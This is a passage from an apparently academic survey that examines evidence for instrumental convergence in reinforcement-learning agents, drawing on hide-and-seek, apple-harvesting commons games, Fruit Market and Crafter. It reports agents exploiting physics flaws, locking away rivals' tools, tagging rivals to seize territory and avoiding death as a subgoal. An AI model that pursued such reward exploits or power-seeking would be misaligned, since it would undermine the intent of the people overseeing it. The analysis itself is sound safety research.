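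The hiders gain when the seekers lose, so they also benefit from taking away anything that helps a seeker. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the locked boxes and ramps as an example of agents taking control of resources for instrumental reasons. It adds that competition gives agents an incentive to control what would be useful to their opponents, as well as what they can use themselves. Omohundro's chess robot seeks money to spend, but a hider that locks a ramp at the edge of the arena has no use for the ramp itself. The hider becomes more secure by limiting what the seekers can do. Turner and colleagues' theorems are for a single agent, so they are of little help in understanding this kind of step.

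Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour, that early versions of the arena had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers stopped this by adding outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. Agents then found flaws in the physics. For example, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle to make it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

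According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted strategies like those a person might try. The agents therefore developed forts and locked ramps in a world that had been adjusted to rule out at least one easier way to win. In the endless arena, with the same reward for staying out of sight, the best strategy was to use a portable wall and a head start. Dharna and colleagues classify hide-and-seek as a case of agents exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

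The designers' choices explain only some of the agents' behavior. They built ramps for climbing and gave agents the ability to lock objects, so it is not very surprising that agents climbed ramps and locked things. But they did not intend boxes to be used for surfing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. The hiders also found two ways to deprive seekers of a ramp, by locking it and by forcing it through a wall. These methods have little in common except their effect on the seekers, which is what we would expect if reward for staying hidden drove the learning and locking was one convenient way to get that reward.

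### Playing without the tools

For most of the first 25 million games, hiders simply ran away without using tools, and under some training conditions the agents never got much further. Baker and colleagues varied how much the world changed from game to game. When team sizes, boxes, starting positions and rooms all varied, the agents went through all six stages. With less variation they reached fewer stages, and in the most uniform worlds only two. In some of these worlds, hiders learned to run away with a box as a movable shield. Agents may reach fewer stages in uniform worlds because a hider that always meets the same layout can use a routine specific to that layout, and has less need for a method that works anywhere.

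In the same environment, whether agents learned to lock ramps depended on batch size, the amount of experience the learning algorithm collects before each change to the policy. Baker and colleagues measured batches in chunks of ten steps. With their standard batch of 64,000 chunks, agents took 132 million games to reach ramp locking. Halving the batch hardly changed that number, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, agents never reached ramp locking in the games allotted to them. A seeker's first successes with a ramp are rare, so a small batch may contain too few of them to stand out from chance.

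In another ablation, a test in which researchers remove or change one part of a system, Baker and colleagues changed the value function. This network estimates the return from the current state, like the estimates for the corridor with the key, and the algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. The value function normally had access to the whole arena during training, including objects and agents that the acting agent couldn't see. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents failed to get through the stages with the same amount of computation.

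These results support Turner and Tadepalli's argument that an agent's subgoals can depend on its learning algorithm. They also make it harder to say what a trained hider represents. The value function, which estimates what a situation is worth, is used only in training, so it plays no part when a trained hider locks a ramp. The hider's policy may or may not contain a similar estimate.

Shelters and locked ramps are thus advantages that agents can fail to discover. In this respect the case is better evidence than the key in the corridor, which the agent could not do without. How well a hider does without shelters and locked ramps depends on its opponents. Running away works against clumsy seekers, and an unlocked ramp does no harm while no seeker can climb it. As the seekers improve, these optional advantages come close to what Fourie calls hypothetical necessity.

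In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) study a simpler version of the game, with two hiders, one seeker, a box, a ramp and a single room with one door. They regard ramp defence, the fourth and last stage in this arena, as the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. If they are right, hiders who lock the ramp are playing correctly against the best possible seeker, and a sufficiently good learning algorithm should find this strategy every time.

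The evidence so far fits this. Chen and colleagues obtained all four stages with half as much play as ordinary self-play needed. Their method often starts a game from a situation in which the agents' value estimates are uncertain or changing quickly, rather than from the beginning. While the hiders are learning to build, for example, it tends to place them inside the room, where they can easily discover how to close the door with the box. The agents learned ramp locking sooner, but their final strategy was the same.

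Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the experiment at full scale with the original environment settings, network and algorithm. Their agents also progressed to ramp locking, up to five times faster in wall-clock time than OpenAI had reported. In an arena twice the size, agents still learned to lock ramps but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. Mei and colleagues report results only up to the fourth stage, so their work does not confirm box surfing or the locking of every spare box. Yi Wu, who co-authored the original experiment, also took part in both studies. The two studies are good evidence that ramp locking is not a fluke of one training run, but weaker evidence about other environments, because both kept the same affordances and reward.

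### Other rewards in similar worlds

Some of Baker and colleagues' variants bear on convergence across different goals, although they did not set out to test it. In one, hiders could also earn reward by eating food, and they learned to build their fort with the food inside. In another, the food moved within a region of the arena. If the region was too large, the hiders ignored the food and hid, presumably because pursuing it exposed them to the seekers. Bostrom had allowed for this exception when resources are hard to gather.

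The researchers also tried a game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They expected the hiders to build a fort around the food, but the hiders trapped the seekers instead, which protects the food just as well. The hiders changed what they enclosed when they went from hiding to guarding, but in both games they restricted where the seekers could go. Agents in shared-resource games have learned something similar to trapping, tagging rivals to get them out of the way.

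In the original game, hiders and seekers have exactly opposite rewards, yet both teams learned to try to control the same ramps and boxes. Hiders used the boxes as walls, while seekers rode on them. This modest convergence fits *Toy model*'s prediction about competitive worlds better than Tarsney's opposite prediction. But it is only weak evidence against Tarsney, because hiders risk almost nothing by seizing objects during the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and nobody is losing points.

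These variants also all use competitive rewards. To see what agents do with the objects without an opponent, Baker and colleagues trained some with a reward for exploration alone. These agents kept a count of the states they had visited and earned more for reaching rare ones, a method also used for curiosity-driven agents in other environments. In the simplest version, the count covered only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so an agent earned reward by moving boxes to new places. In a fuller version, it covered everything a hide-and-seek agent observes.

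OpenAI describes the way agents rewarded for novelty moved objects as seemingly undirected, whereas hide-and-seek agents concentrated on activities such as building shelters. The more information the novelty count included, the less the novelty-rewarded agents did with the objects. This comparison helps to show that competition produced the shelters, and that an environment full of boxes and locks does not produce them by itself. It is also evidence against strong convergence, because an agent rewarded for novelty has no use for a shelter and can't move a locked box to a new place without unlocking it first.

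*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the hiders' use of tools as an instrumental goal that made them more powerful. It argues that because power and resources are often instrumental goals too, more intelligent agents might come to seek them even if nobody intends this. The description of the hiders is fair, but the broader claim about power needs evidence from many different goals. Hide-and-seek has only a handful of rewards, and nearly all of them reward one team for the other's failure, whereas an agent with no rival would have no reason to lock a ramp away.

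### What carries over to new tasks

By the sixth stage, hiders routinely lock spare boxes, which helps against seekers that can surf. This behavior would be a persistent drive only if it continued when it no longer helped. Experimenters could test this by freezing the hiders' learning and putting them in an arena where the seekers are visibly walled in for the whole game. Locking boxes there would need to have a disadvantage, such as taking time the hiders could spend eating food. Otherwise, hiders may lock boxes as a precaution with no downside.

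Baker and colleagues ran a different kind of test, which measured whether the agents' skills were useful elsewhere. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek and trained them further on five new tasks, without opponents:

- keeping count of objects that move out of sight
- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover
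- moving boxes onto marked sites
- building a shelter around a cylinder

For comparison, agents that had previously trained on exploration and agents that started from scratch received the same further training. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with higher scores than both other groups on three of the five tasks, the two that involve locking and the one with marked sites, though the improvement was not large. They had no such advantage in counting, which has little to do with hide-and-seek, or in building a shelter around a cylinder, where they might have been expected to do best.

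The shelter result is the most informative. When hiding from seekers, these agents could assemble boxes into a shelter with some precision. Even after a small amount of further training, they could not use that ability to enclose a cylinder when no seekers were present. OpenAI attributes the mixed results to skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". An agent that represented an enclosed space as a goal, and could build one, should have needed little practice to build one around something else. The result is better explained by a policy that learned what to do with boxes in one game than by a planner that works out each time whether a shelter would help. It is not conclusive, because the new task also changed what the agent observed and when it was rewarded.

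Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, was similarly cautious, saying in Quanta Magazine that the behaviour looked humanlike but that the knowledge behind it might not be organized in a humanlike way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not involved, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them an animal's ability to solve problems it has never met. The transfer results suggest that these agents were closer to the first.

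In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), pretrained AI models, which start with general knowledge, played a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The models saw the arena only as video images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and added notes to a playbook for the next round. Hiders built a shelter from panels within 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls within 50.

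Chi and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a measure of efficiency, because their models already knew about objects, tools and geometry and only had to learn how to handle them in this world. The models' training data may also have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment. Their play shows that an agent that already has the concept of a barricade can easily think of using one, but not that training on the outcome of a game would produce the concept.

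## Competition over shared resources: tagging, exclusion and territory

Hide-and-seek rewards each team for the other's failure, but in shared-resource games agents earn reward only for what they collect. Rivals matter only because they collect from the same supply. Each agent usually has a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play, and using it earns no reward. Experimenters can vary how scarce the resource is, or how easily one agent can keep others away from it, to test whether agents attack one another only when doing so helps them collect more.

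### Gathering: two agents and a patch of apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on a gridworld game called Gathering. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappears for a fixed number of steps. Hits do not directly change either agent's reward. Each agent learned separately with DQN, which estimates the return from every available action, and treated the other as part of its environment.

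The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured the agents' firing rate over the time both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training and lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

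Whether tagging a rival is worthwhile depends on how fast apples appear and how long the rival is removed. Suppose each agent can collect at most one apple every two steps. If the patch produces one apple per step, both agents can collect at full speed, and removing one doesn't help the other. If the patch produces only 0.4 apples per step, each agent gets 0.2 per step when they share it, while an agent on its own gets 0.4. A 25-step time-out then gains the attacker 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples. If hitting the rival takes five steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, it gives up 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple, so the attack is worthwhile. With a 3-step time-out, the attacker gains only 0.6 apples, less than it gives up.

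An attacker gives up apples first and gains extra ones later, so the discount factor also matters. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 25-step time-out gains the attacker 4.2 discounted apples for 1.0 given up, but at 0.8 it gains only 0.33 for 0.67 given up. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more. When apples were very abundant, however, even these agents did not learn to attack, because apples returned faster than one agent could collect them.

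Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the cost of conflict, since the victim loses more when it is longer. A longer time-out also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, so varying its length does not separate attacks made for gain from those made to avoid being hit first. Both motives were present in the payoffs. The researchers matched policies trained in peaceful conditions against policies trained in aggressive ones and recorded what each earned. Where the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking earns more reward whatever the other agent does. Two attackers took turns having the apples to themselves, but a peaceful agent facing an attacker never had them to itself.

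In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks attacked more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. The effect of network size depends on the game. In Wolfpack, a second game in which two agents hunt a prey, larger networks led to more cooperation because the coordinated hunt was the harder skill to learn. Agents in Gathering attacked less when they had a larger store of past experience to learn from. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra practice improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

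### The commons game: a stock that can run out

In Gathering, apples grow back whatever the agents do, so only the experimenters can make them scarce. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the agents can cause scarcity. The chance that an apple grows back on a given step depends on how many other apples lie within two squares. It is 10 per cent with more than four, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. A patch picked bare therefore stays bare until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. Twelve agents play at once, each with its own DQN network. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, carries no direct reward or penalty.

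An agent's return says little about the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues also tracked measures of the group as a whole. One of them is equality:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here N is the number of agents and Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects in a game. The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. E is 1 if everyone collects the same number, and 1/12 if one of twelve agents takes every apple. Another measure is peace:

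P = (N × T − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

T is the length of the game, so P is the average number of agents in play. If there are 120 hits in a game of 1,000 steps, the twelve agents spend a total of 3,000 steps in time-out, and P is 9. Unlike the firing rate in Gathering, this measure excludes shots that miss, and it counts accidental and aimed hits equally. A third measure, sustainability, is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady collection throughout a 1,000-step game gives about 500, and a lower number means the apples ran out early.

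Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. At first, the agents moved at random and ate apples when they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful, so tagging brought no benefit, and the agents soon learned not to do it.

From about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding apples that the stock could not recover, and no apples were left halfway through a game. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

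From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. They gradually began tagging each other when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell steadily, while the total harvest and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always in time-out, fewer were harvesting at once, and the apples had time to grow back.

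The reward and the beam were the same in all three phases. As with the ramps in hide-and-seek, an action that had been useless became valuable because of what other agents had learned. The learning algorithm also helped, because DQN agents choose some of their actions at random. In this experiment, that share fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. With eight actions available, an agent that had given up tagging would still fire by chance at least once every 80 steps on average, or about a dozen times per game, so it could discover when firing had become useful.

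### Removing the beam, the rivals and the walls

When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, sustainability ended up considerably lower and agents often used up the apples before the end of the game, so tagging contributed to the recovery. This benefit to the group was a side effect, because each agent's reward depended only on its own harvest.

A lone agent on a small map, with no rivals to remove, learned a nearly optimal route that left enough apples for the supply to regrow. The agents in the larger game could presumably have learned restraint too, but when many agents share the apples, any apple that one leaves is usually eaten by another agent.

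In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to use the tagging beam to keep the others out of a territory and harvested apples there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. Across repeated runs, the agents that could tag ranged over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. Like the hiders that trapped seekers to protect food, they protected a resource by controlling where others could go. This is the clearest case of exclusion in these experiments, but the designers had given only one agent the ability to tag.

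To see whether exclusion would also arise among equals, Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag and built maps with four regions of apples. Three maps had the same apples in the same places, but one gave each region a single entrance, another gave each region three, and the third had no interior walls. Outcomes were most unequal with single entrances, because an agent could more easily keep the others out. The first agent to learn how could take most of the apples for a long time, although the others eventually caught up. Where exclusion was harder, learning early gave no lasting advantage. On a fourth map, which had single entrances and one region where apples grew more densely, the others never caught up.

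Perolat and colleagues also measured how an agent's benefit from tagging changed with the number of other taggers. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging, however many others tagged. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which everyone tags, but the group collected the most when seven of the players did not tag. Although tagging can save the apples, agents can tag more often than is good for the group.

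### Whether the recovery happens again

Later studies have not consistently reproduced the third phase. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the original pattern with DQN, but in only a single reported run. They also trained agents with PPO, a more widely used algorithm that updates a policy only on games played with its current version. These agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once greedy behaviour dominates, a PPO agent's new experience contains little else to learn from. A DQN agent also learns from stored experience.

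DQN does not guarantee a recovery either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten DQN agents on a version of the game with a time-out beam and averaged the results of ten runs. The average return of agents rewarded only for apples reached about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50. The average step at which they collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. These agents spent more time in time-out than agents trained with the added reward described below, so conflict alone does not bring the apples back.

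Wu then added a reward for reputation. Agents formed opinions of one another from what they saw, and in some versions they shared these opinions. An agent lost reputation for eating one of the last two apples an observer could see or for tagging an agent in good standing, and gained reputation for leaving such an apple alone. The agents tagged each other less, and their average returns rose sharply, to over 110. But this restraint is not an instrumental subgoal in the sense used here, because the designer rewarded it directly.

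The effect of walls is also less general than results on the original maps suggest. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained seven PPO agents on three maps that differ in how easy the apples are to defend. They also varied how much an agent's reward depended on the apples others collected.

| Map | Only the agent's own apples count | Others' apples count a quarter as much | All apples count equally |
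|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 342 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 338 |

Selfish agents had similarly low average returns on all three maps and left fewer than two apples standing on average. If some of them had learned to guard a room and harvest it sustainably, returns should have been clearly higher on the map with one entrance. The walls made a large difference only when agents also gained a little from each other's harvest.

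Guo and colleagues did not report how often the agents tagged each other, and both their game and their algorithm differ from the original. Apples grow back with a probability of at most 2.5 per cent per step, a quarter of the original maximum, so an agent guarding a patch waits longer to benefit. The result probably isn't explained by the fact that most of the selfish agents shared a single network. Sharing could prevent any one agent from being the first to learn to exclude others, but agents with separate networks had essentially the same learning curves.

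These studies suggest that agents with a tagging beam, a scarce resource and a defensible room can benefit from excluding others but may not learn to do so. Perolat and colleagues showed that territorial behavior can emerge when agents are trained on outcomes. How reliably it emerges appears to depend on the algorithm, how fast the resource regrows and probably other details that nobody has yet isolated.

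### A conditional means or a drive?

Agents had the same beam whether apples were plentiful or scarce, but used it mostly when apples were scarce. This is better explained by agents using the beam when it increases their reward than by a general tendency to attack. However, most of the evidence concerns what training produces under each condition. In Gathering, the peaceful and aggressive agents were trained separately, in different environments. In the commons game, the same agents went from peace to conflict, but only after hundreds of further episodes of learning. Neither result shows that a trained agent that is no longer learning would stop firing if apples became plentiful.

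The start of the third phase is some evidence that a single policy can make this distinction, since agents at first tagged each other when apples were very scarce. The later spread of tagging to richer conditions is harder to interpret. It may have been good strategy, because a rival in a rich patch can destroy future growth as well as take apples, or the agents may have overgeneralized tagging to situations where it did not help. To find out, researchers could freeze the agents late in training and move them to a map where apples regrow too fast for twelve agents to exhaust.

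In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took policies trained in scarcity and played them in games with other apple and time-out settings to calculate payoffs. They reported the payoffs but not how often agents fired the tagging beam, so the results do not show whether the aggression persisted.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) includes a small experiment that tests whether agents harm a rival when doing so earns them no apples. Two agents are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes the other agent's remaining apples without receiving them. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did not press the button, so this training did not produce a general tendency to deprive rivals. Agents with an added penalty for earning less than others did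 press it, since lowering the other's earnings reduced their penalty. However, these agents had never competed for the same apples, so the experiment can't show whether agents with a history of tagging would press the button.

What the weapon does to its target also matters. In their version of the commons game, Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out with a fine that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from its target. A fined agent can keep eating, so the fine does not immediately leave more apples for others. Groups of selfish agents overharvested in this version. When only one agent in five had the added penalty for earning less than others, it fined those who took too much, and the group harvested sustainably. The penalty gave that agent a direct reason to reduce others' earnings, so its policing is weaker evidence of an instrumental subgoal than tagging others to get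 more apples.

An agent can also learn aggression because of another agent's reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes agents that competed for territory and had no special reward for zapping each other, but became fairly aggressive because they trained alongside agents that did. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) gives the same explanation for an agent that often invades its neighbours' territory in a related game. To show that an agent's aggression came from competition over the resource, one therefore needs to know the rewards of the agents it trained with as well as its own.

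These games are better evidence than hide-and-seek that removing rivals can be instrumental, because each agent's reward is not defined by how well the others do. Tagging also takes time that an agent could spend eating, whereas the hiders gave up almost nothing by locking boxes. The agents tagged anyway, which favours *Toy model*'s prediction about competitive worlds over Tarsney's. This support is limited because nearly all these agents had the same goal, collecting apples.

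Policies written by a language model can include fighting for other reasons. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked language models to write programs that play Gathering, with ten agents all running the same program. The models revised each program after seeing how it had performed. They wrote elaborate combat routines when they saw only the average reward per agent. When they also saw measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map so that each agent collected the apples nearest to it and never attacked. The instructions in both cases were to maximize reward per agent.

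Under that objective, attacking has little benefit. If one copy of the program takes apples from another, the average stays the same, and time spent aiming tends to lower it. Apples in Gathering also return at a fixed rate, so there is no stock to protect by removing rivals. With the stronger of the two models, both kinds of feedback led to almost the same total harvest, 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step. The combat routines may come more from what the models had learned about such games than from any advantage in fighting. Language-model agents that need food to survive can also depart from the scarcity pattern. In *TerraLingua* (2026), they were more aggressive when food was abundant than when it was moderately scarce.

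## Gathering resources and staying alive under different rewards

Agents in the apple games fought over apples, which earned them reward directly. To test Omohundro's and Bostrom's broader prediction, researchers need to train agents on different rewards, in worlds where the agents can gather things that earn no reward in themselves.

### Hoarding and ordinary gathering

Almost every task needs resources, so an agent that gathers what it needs may have learned nothing more than the task. Hoarding, or holding more than the agent could use in the rest of the task, would be a clearer sign of a drive. For example, an agent that can eat one apple per step and has ten steps left is hoarding if it holds eleven apples. Leftovers alone don't prove hoarding, because it makes sense to keep a reserve when the agent can't tell when a run will end or whether food will run short.

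*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each run takes place on a new random map of 64 × 64 cells and ends after 10,000 steps or when the agent dies. The agent gets hungry, thirsty and tired, and zombies attack it, especially at night. It can collect wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds and use them to make tools. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of them in a run. It also gets a reward of −0.1 for every health point it loses and 0.1 for every point it regains.

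An agent therefore earns 1 for the first piece of wood and nothing for the second. It still needs more wood, because making tools uses wood up and each new kind of tool is another achievement. To collect a diamond, for example, an agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, which the agent can mine only with a wooden pickaxe. Collecting the extra wood is instrumental, but any agent that gets a diamond has to do it, so it is what Fourie calls hypothetical necessity.

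Staying alive in Crafter is also mostly instrumental. An agent starts with 9 health points and gains or loses 0.1 reward for each point it gains or loses. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to between −0.9 and 0 over a whole run, depending only on the agent's final health. Dying therefore directly reduces the total reward by at most 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. An agent that dies when it could still have unlocked three achievements loses far more by missing them.

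Hafner reports that agents trained on this reward dug tunnels and built bridges, houses and plantations. Crafter does not directly reward building a house, but a house keeps monsters away while the agent sleeps, and waking up safely is an achievement. Placing a first stone or a first plant is also an achievement, so agents learn the separate steps of building from direct reward. How they use those steps is better evidence of an instrumental subgoal than the steps themselves.

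The learning algorithm affected how much agents gathered. With the same reward and a million steps of training, Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, learned to drink and forage for food. PPO occasionally also collected coal and made stone tools. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world, did both more often and sometimes grew fruit. Its average return was 9.0, compared with 14.3 for human experts and 2.1 for random actions. Even DreamerV2 still had many uses for its materials, so stockpiling wood would not have counted as hoarding.

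An agent's senses and the size of its world can also affect whether it learns to gather resources. In simulations from *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), agents could travel inland from a beach to find resources. Those with a compass developed this behaviour much more consistently than those without, and larger worlds made it more consistent still. Agents that fail to gather a resource may simply be unable to find their way to it.

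### A market for spare fruit

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, created Fruit Market, a world in which agents can carry food instead of eating it. Ten agents harvest apples and bananas for 1,000 steps. Half are apple farmers, who harvest a ripe apple tree immediately but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the harvesting odds and rewards are reversed.

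Agents can advertise offers such as one apple for two bananas, and the environment swaps the fruit when two nearby agents make compatible offers. Each cell an agent moves reduces its reward by 0.25. Agents get no reward for holding or trading fruit.

Each agent also has a hunger level, which starts at 30, falls by 1 per step and returns to 30 when the agent eats. At zero, the agent loses 1 reward per step until it eats again. This penalty makes it worth keeping food in reserve. For example, suppose an apple farmer has just eaten, has one apple left, and will be 12 steps from the nearest fruit when its hunger level reaches zero. It earns 1 whether it eats the apple now or later, but saving the apple avoids about 12 points of hunger penalty. Without the penalty, the agent gains nothing by waiting, and discounting makes it slightly better to eat at once.

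Johanson and colleagues trained separate populations with and without the penalty. Agents trained with it carried extra fruit of the kind they harvested easily and soon learned to trade it. Agents trained without it carried fewer than one apple and one banana on average and hardly ever traded. Apple farmers in these populations spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas for themselves.

In a third version, there was no hunger penalty, but agents could harvest only their own kind of fruit. At first they ate it almost immediately. After about 30 million training steps, they began to carry extra fruit, around the time trade began.

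These agents kept a reserve when it protected them from hunger or could buy something better, and otherwise they ate what they had. This behavior fits a conditional instrumental subgoal and does not support the idea of a general drive to accumulate. The hunger penalty also helped trade emerge, which the designers had not planned at first. Trade did not appear in an early version of the game without the penalty, because agents that ate all their fruit at once had none left with which to discover trading.

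Agents that Johanson and colleagues call merchants gained fruit by trading between regions with different exchange rates. On one map, apples were common on one side and bananas on the other, with few trees in between. Agents in the apple region usually traded three apples for one banana, while those in the banana region traded three bananas for two apples. An apple farmer in the middle could turn two bananas into six apples, then six apples into nine bananas. Eating the original two bananas would have earned a reward of 16, while eating all nine would earn 72, minus the penalty for the journey.

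When the middle region had a quarter of the usual density of trees, half of the eight agents there learned to act as merchants. Merchants among the apple farmers earned 22 per cent more than the other apple farmers in the region, and merchants among the banana farmers earned 32 per cent more than the other banana farmers there. No merchants appeared when tree density was at least half the usual level.

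Buying fruit for resale passes two of the tests for an instrumental subgoal. It had no reward of its own, and the half of the agents that didn't do it still did reasonably well. It is also sophisticated behavior for agents that learned everything from reward, because they had to give up food worth 8 points to get food worth 1. It is weaker as evidence of convergence, because although apple and banana farmers both bought up the fruit they liked less, their rewards are the same with the two fruits swapped.

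The merchants did not build up large stocks. Johanson and colleagues recorded how much fruit agents in the middle region harvested, bought, ate and sold. In five versions of the map, the averages for each type of farmer imply that an agent ended a run with between one and about four pieces of each kind of fruit. An agent can eat four apples in four steps, so four apples are too many to finish only when three or fewer steps remain. Agents also can't see a clock, though they have a memory and might learn to estimate the time. These leftovers are too small to count as evidence of hoarding.

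The algorithm again made a large difference. The successful agents used V-MPO, a method from 2019. Johanson and colleagues also trained 16 agents with the older A2C method, and only eight ever scored more than −970. An agent that stands still and never eats scores −970, because it goes hungry for all but the first 30 steps. The A2C agents did not learn to trade in this version of the game.

The following table compares what designers rewarded with what agents gathered.

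| World | Reward | What agents gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1 for each first achievement, ±0.1 per health point | Food, water and materials, many of them needed for further achievements |
| Fruit Market with hunger | 1 or 8 per fruit eaten, −1 per hungry step | A small reserve of the fruit they harvest easily |
| Fruit Market without hunger | 1 or 8 per fruit eaten | Less than one fruit of each kind at a time |
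| Fruit Market without hunger, one kind of harvest per agent | 1 or 8 per fruit eaten | No reserve at first, then extra fruit to trade |
| Fruit Market with few trees in the middle | 1 or 8 per fruit eaten, −1 per hungry step | Fruit to resell in another region, with a few pieces left over |

Most of this gathering either earned reward directly or supplied something the agents needed to earn it, and none of it shows hoarding. Some environments reward agents directly for keeping reserves. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes ForageWorld, a survival game based on Crafter in which agents earn reward only while their health, food, drink and energy are all above half.

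Strategy games such as StarCraft II are not much more informative, although players gather resources throughout. Players can't build an army without gathering minerals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, also began by imitating human players, who already gathered them.

### Curious agents that avoid dying

Self-preservation is easier to compare across rewards, since most games have some form of death. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. A neural network predicted features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. The agent received more reward when the network's error was larger. As the network learned, the agent gradually received less reward for familiar parts of a game.

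Burda and colleagues also had to decide how the player's death should affect the return. RL algorithms normally receive a signal that a run has ended, after which no more reward counts. As with the maze agent and its off switch, this alone can give an agent a reason to stay alive or to die quickly. An agent can even learn a game from this signal alone. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive learns to score highly.

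The researchers therefore removed the signal. For these agents, death was just another change of screen, and they kept collecting reward when the next game started. They still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to a part of the game they had seen many times, where the network predicted nearly everything correctly.

Suppose the start of a game earns a curious agent 0.1 per step, a newly discovered area earns 0.5, and the agent needs 50 steps to get back there after dying. Each death then loses it 50 × 0.4 = 20 points of curiosity reward, before discounting. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated the longer a player survives, and losing the last life resets it to a uniform wall. The curious agents kept the ball in play, and this also raised their game score, which they couldn't see.

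Burda and colleagues saw a similar result in Pong, a table-tennis game, when they rewarded both players for curiosity. The rallies lengthened until the games lasted so long that the Atari emulator stopped responding to the players. Agents rewarded for winning would have tried to end each rally in their own favour.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives a similar explanation for an earlier agent that learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. If enemies kill the agent early, it sees only a small part of the game and soon runs out of new things to see.

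Breakout comes close to the comparison that a claim of convergence requires, because a reward for points and a reward for surprise differ in substance but both make it useful to keep the ball in play in the same game. The experimenters also ensured that death did not end the reward, so for the agents rewarded for surprise, survival was instrumental to reaching unfamiliar screens.

It is less clear how far this extends to other environments. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers often lead players from one new challenge to the next, so seeking novelty also tends to raise the score. With the better of their two main methods, curious agents outscored random ones in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In some others, such as Ice Hockey, they did worse than random.

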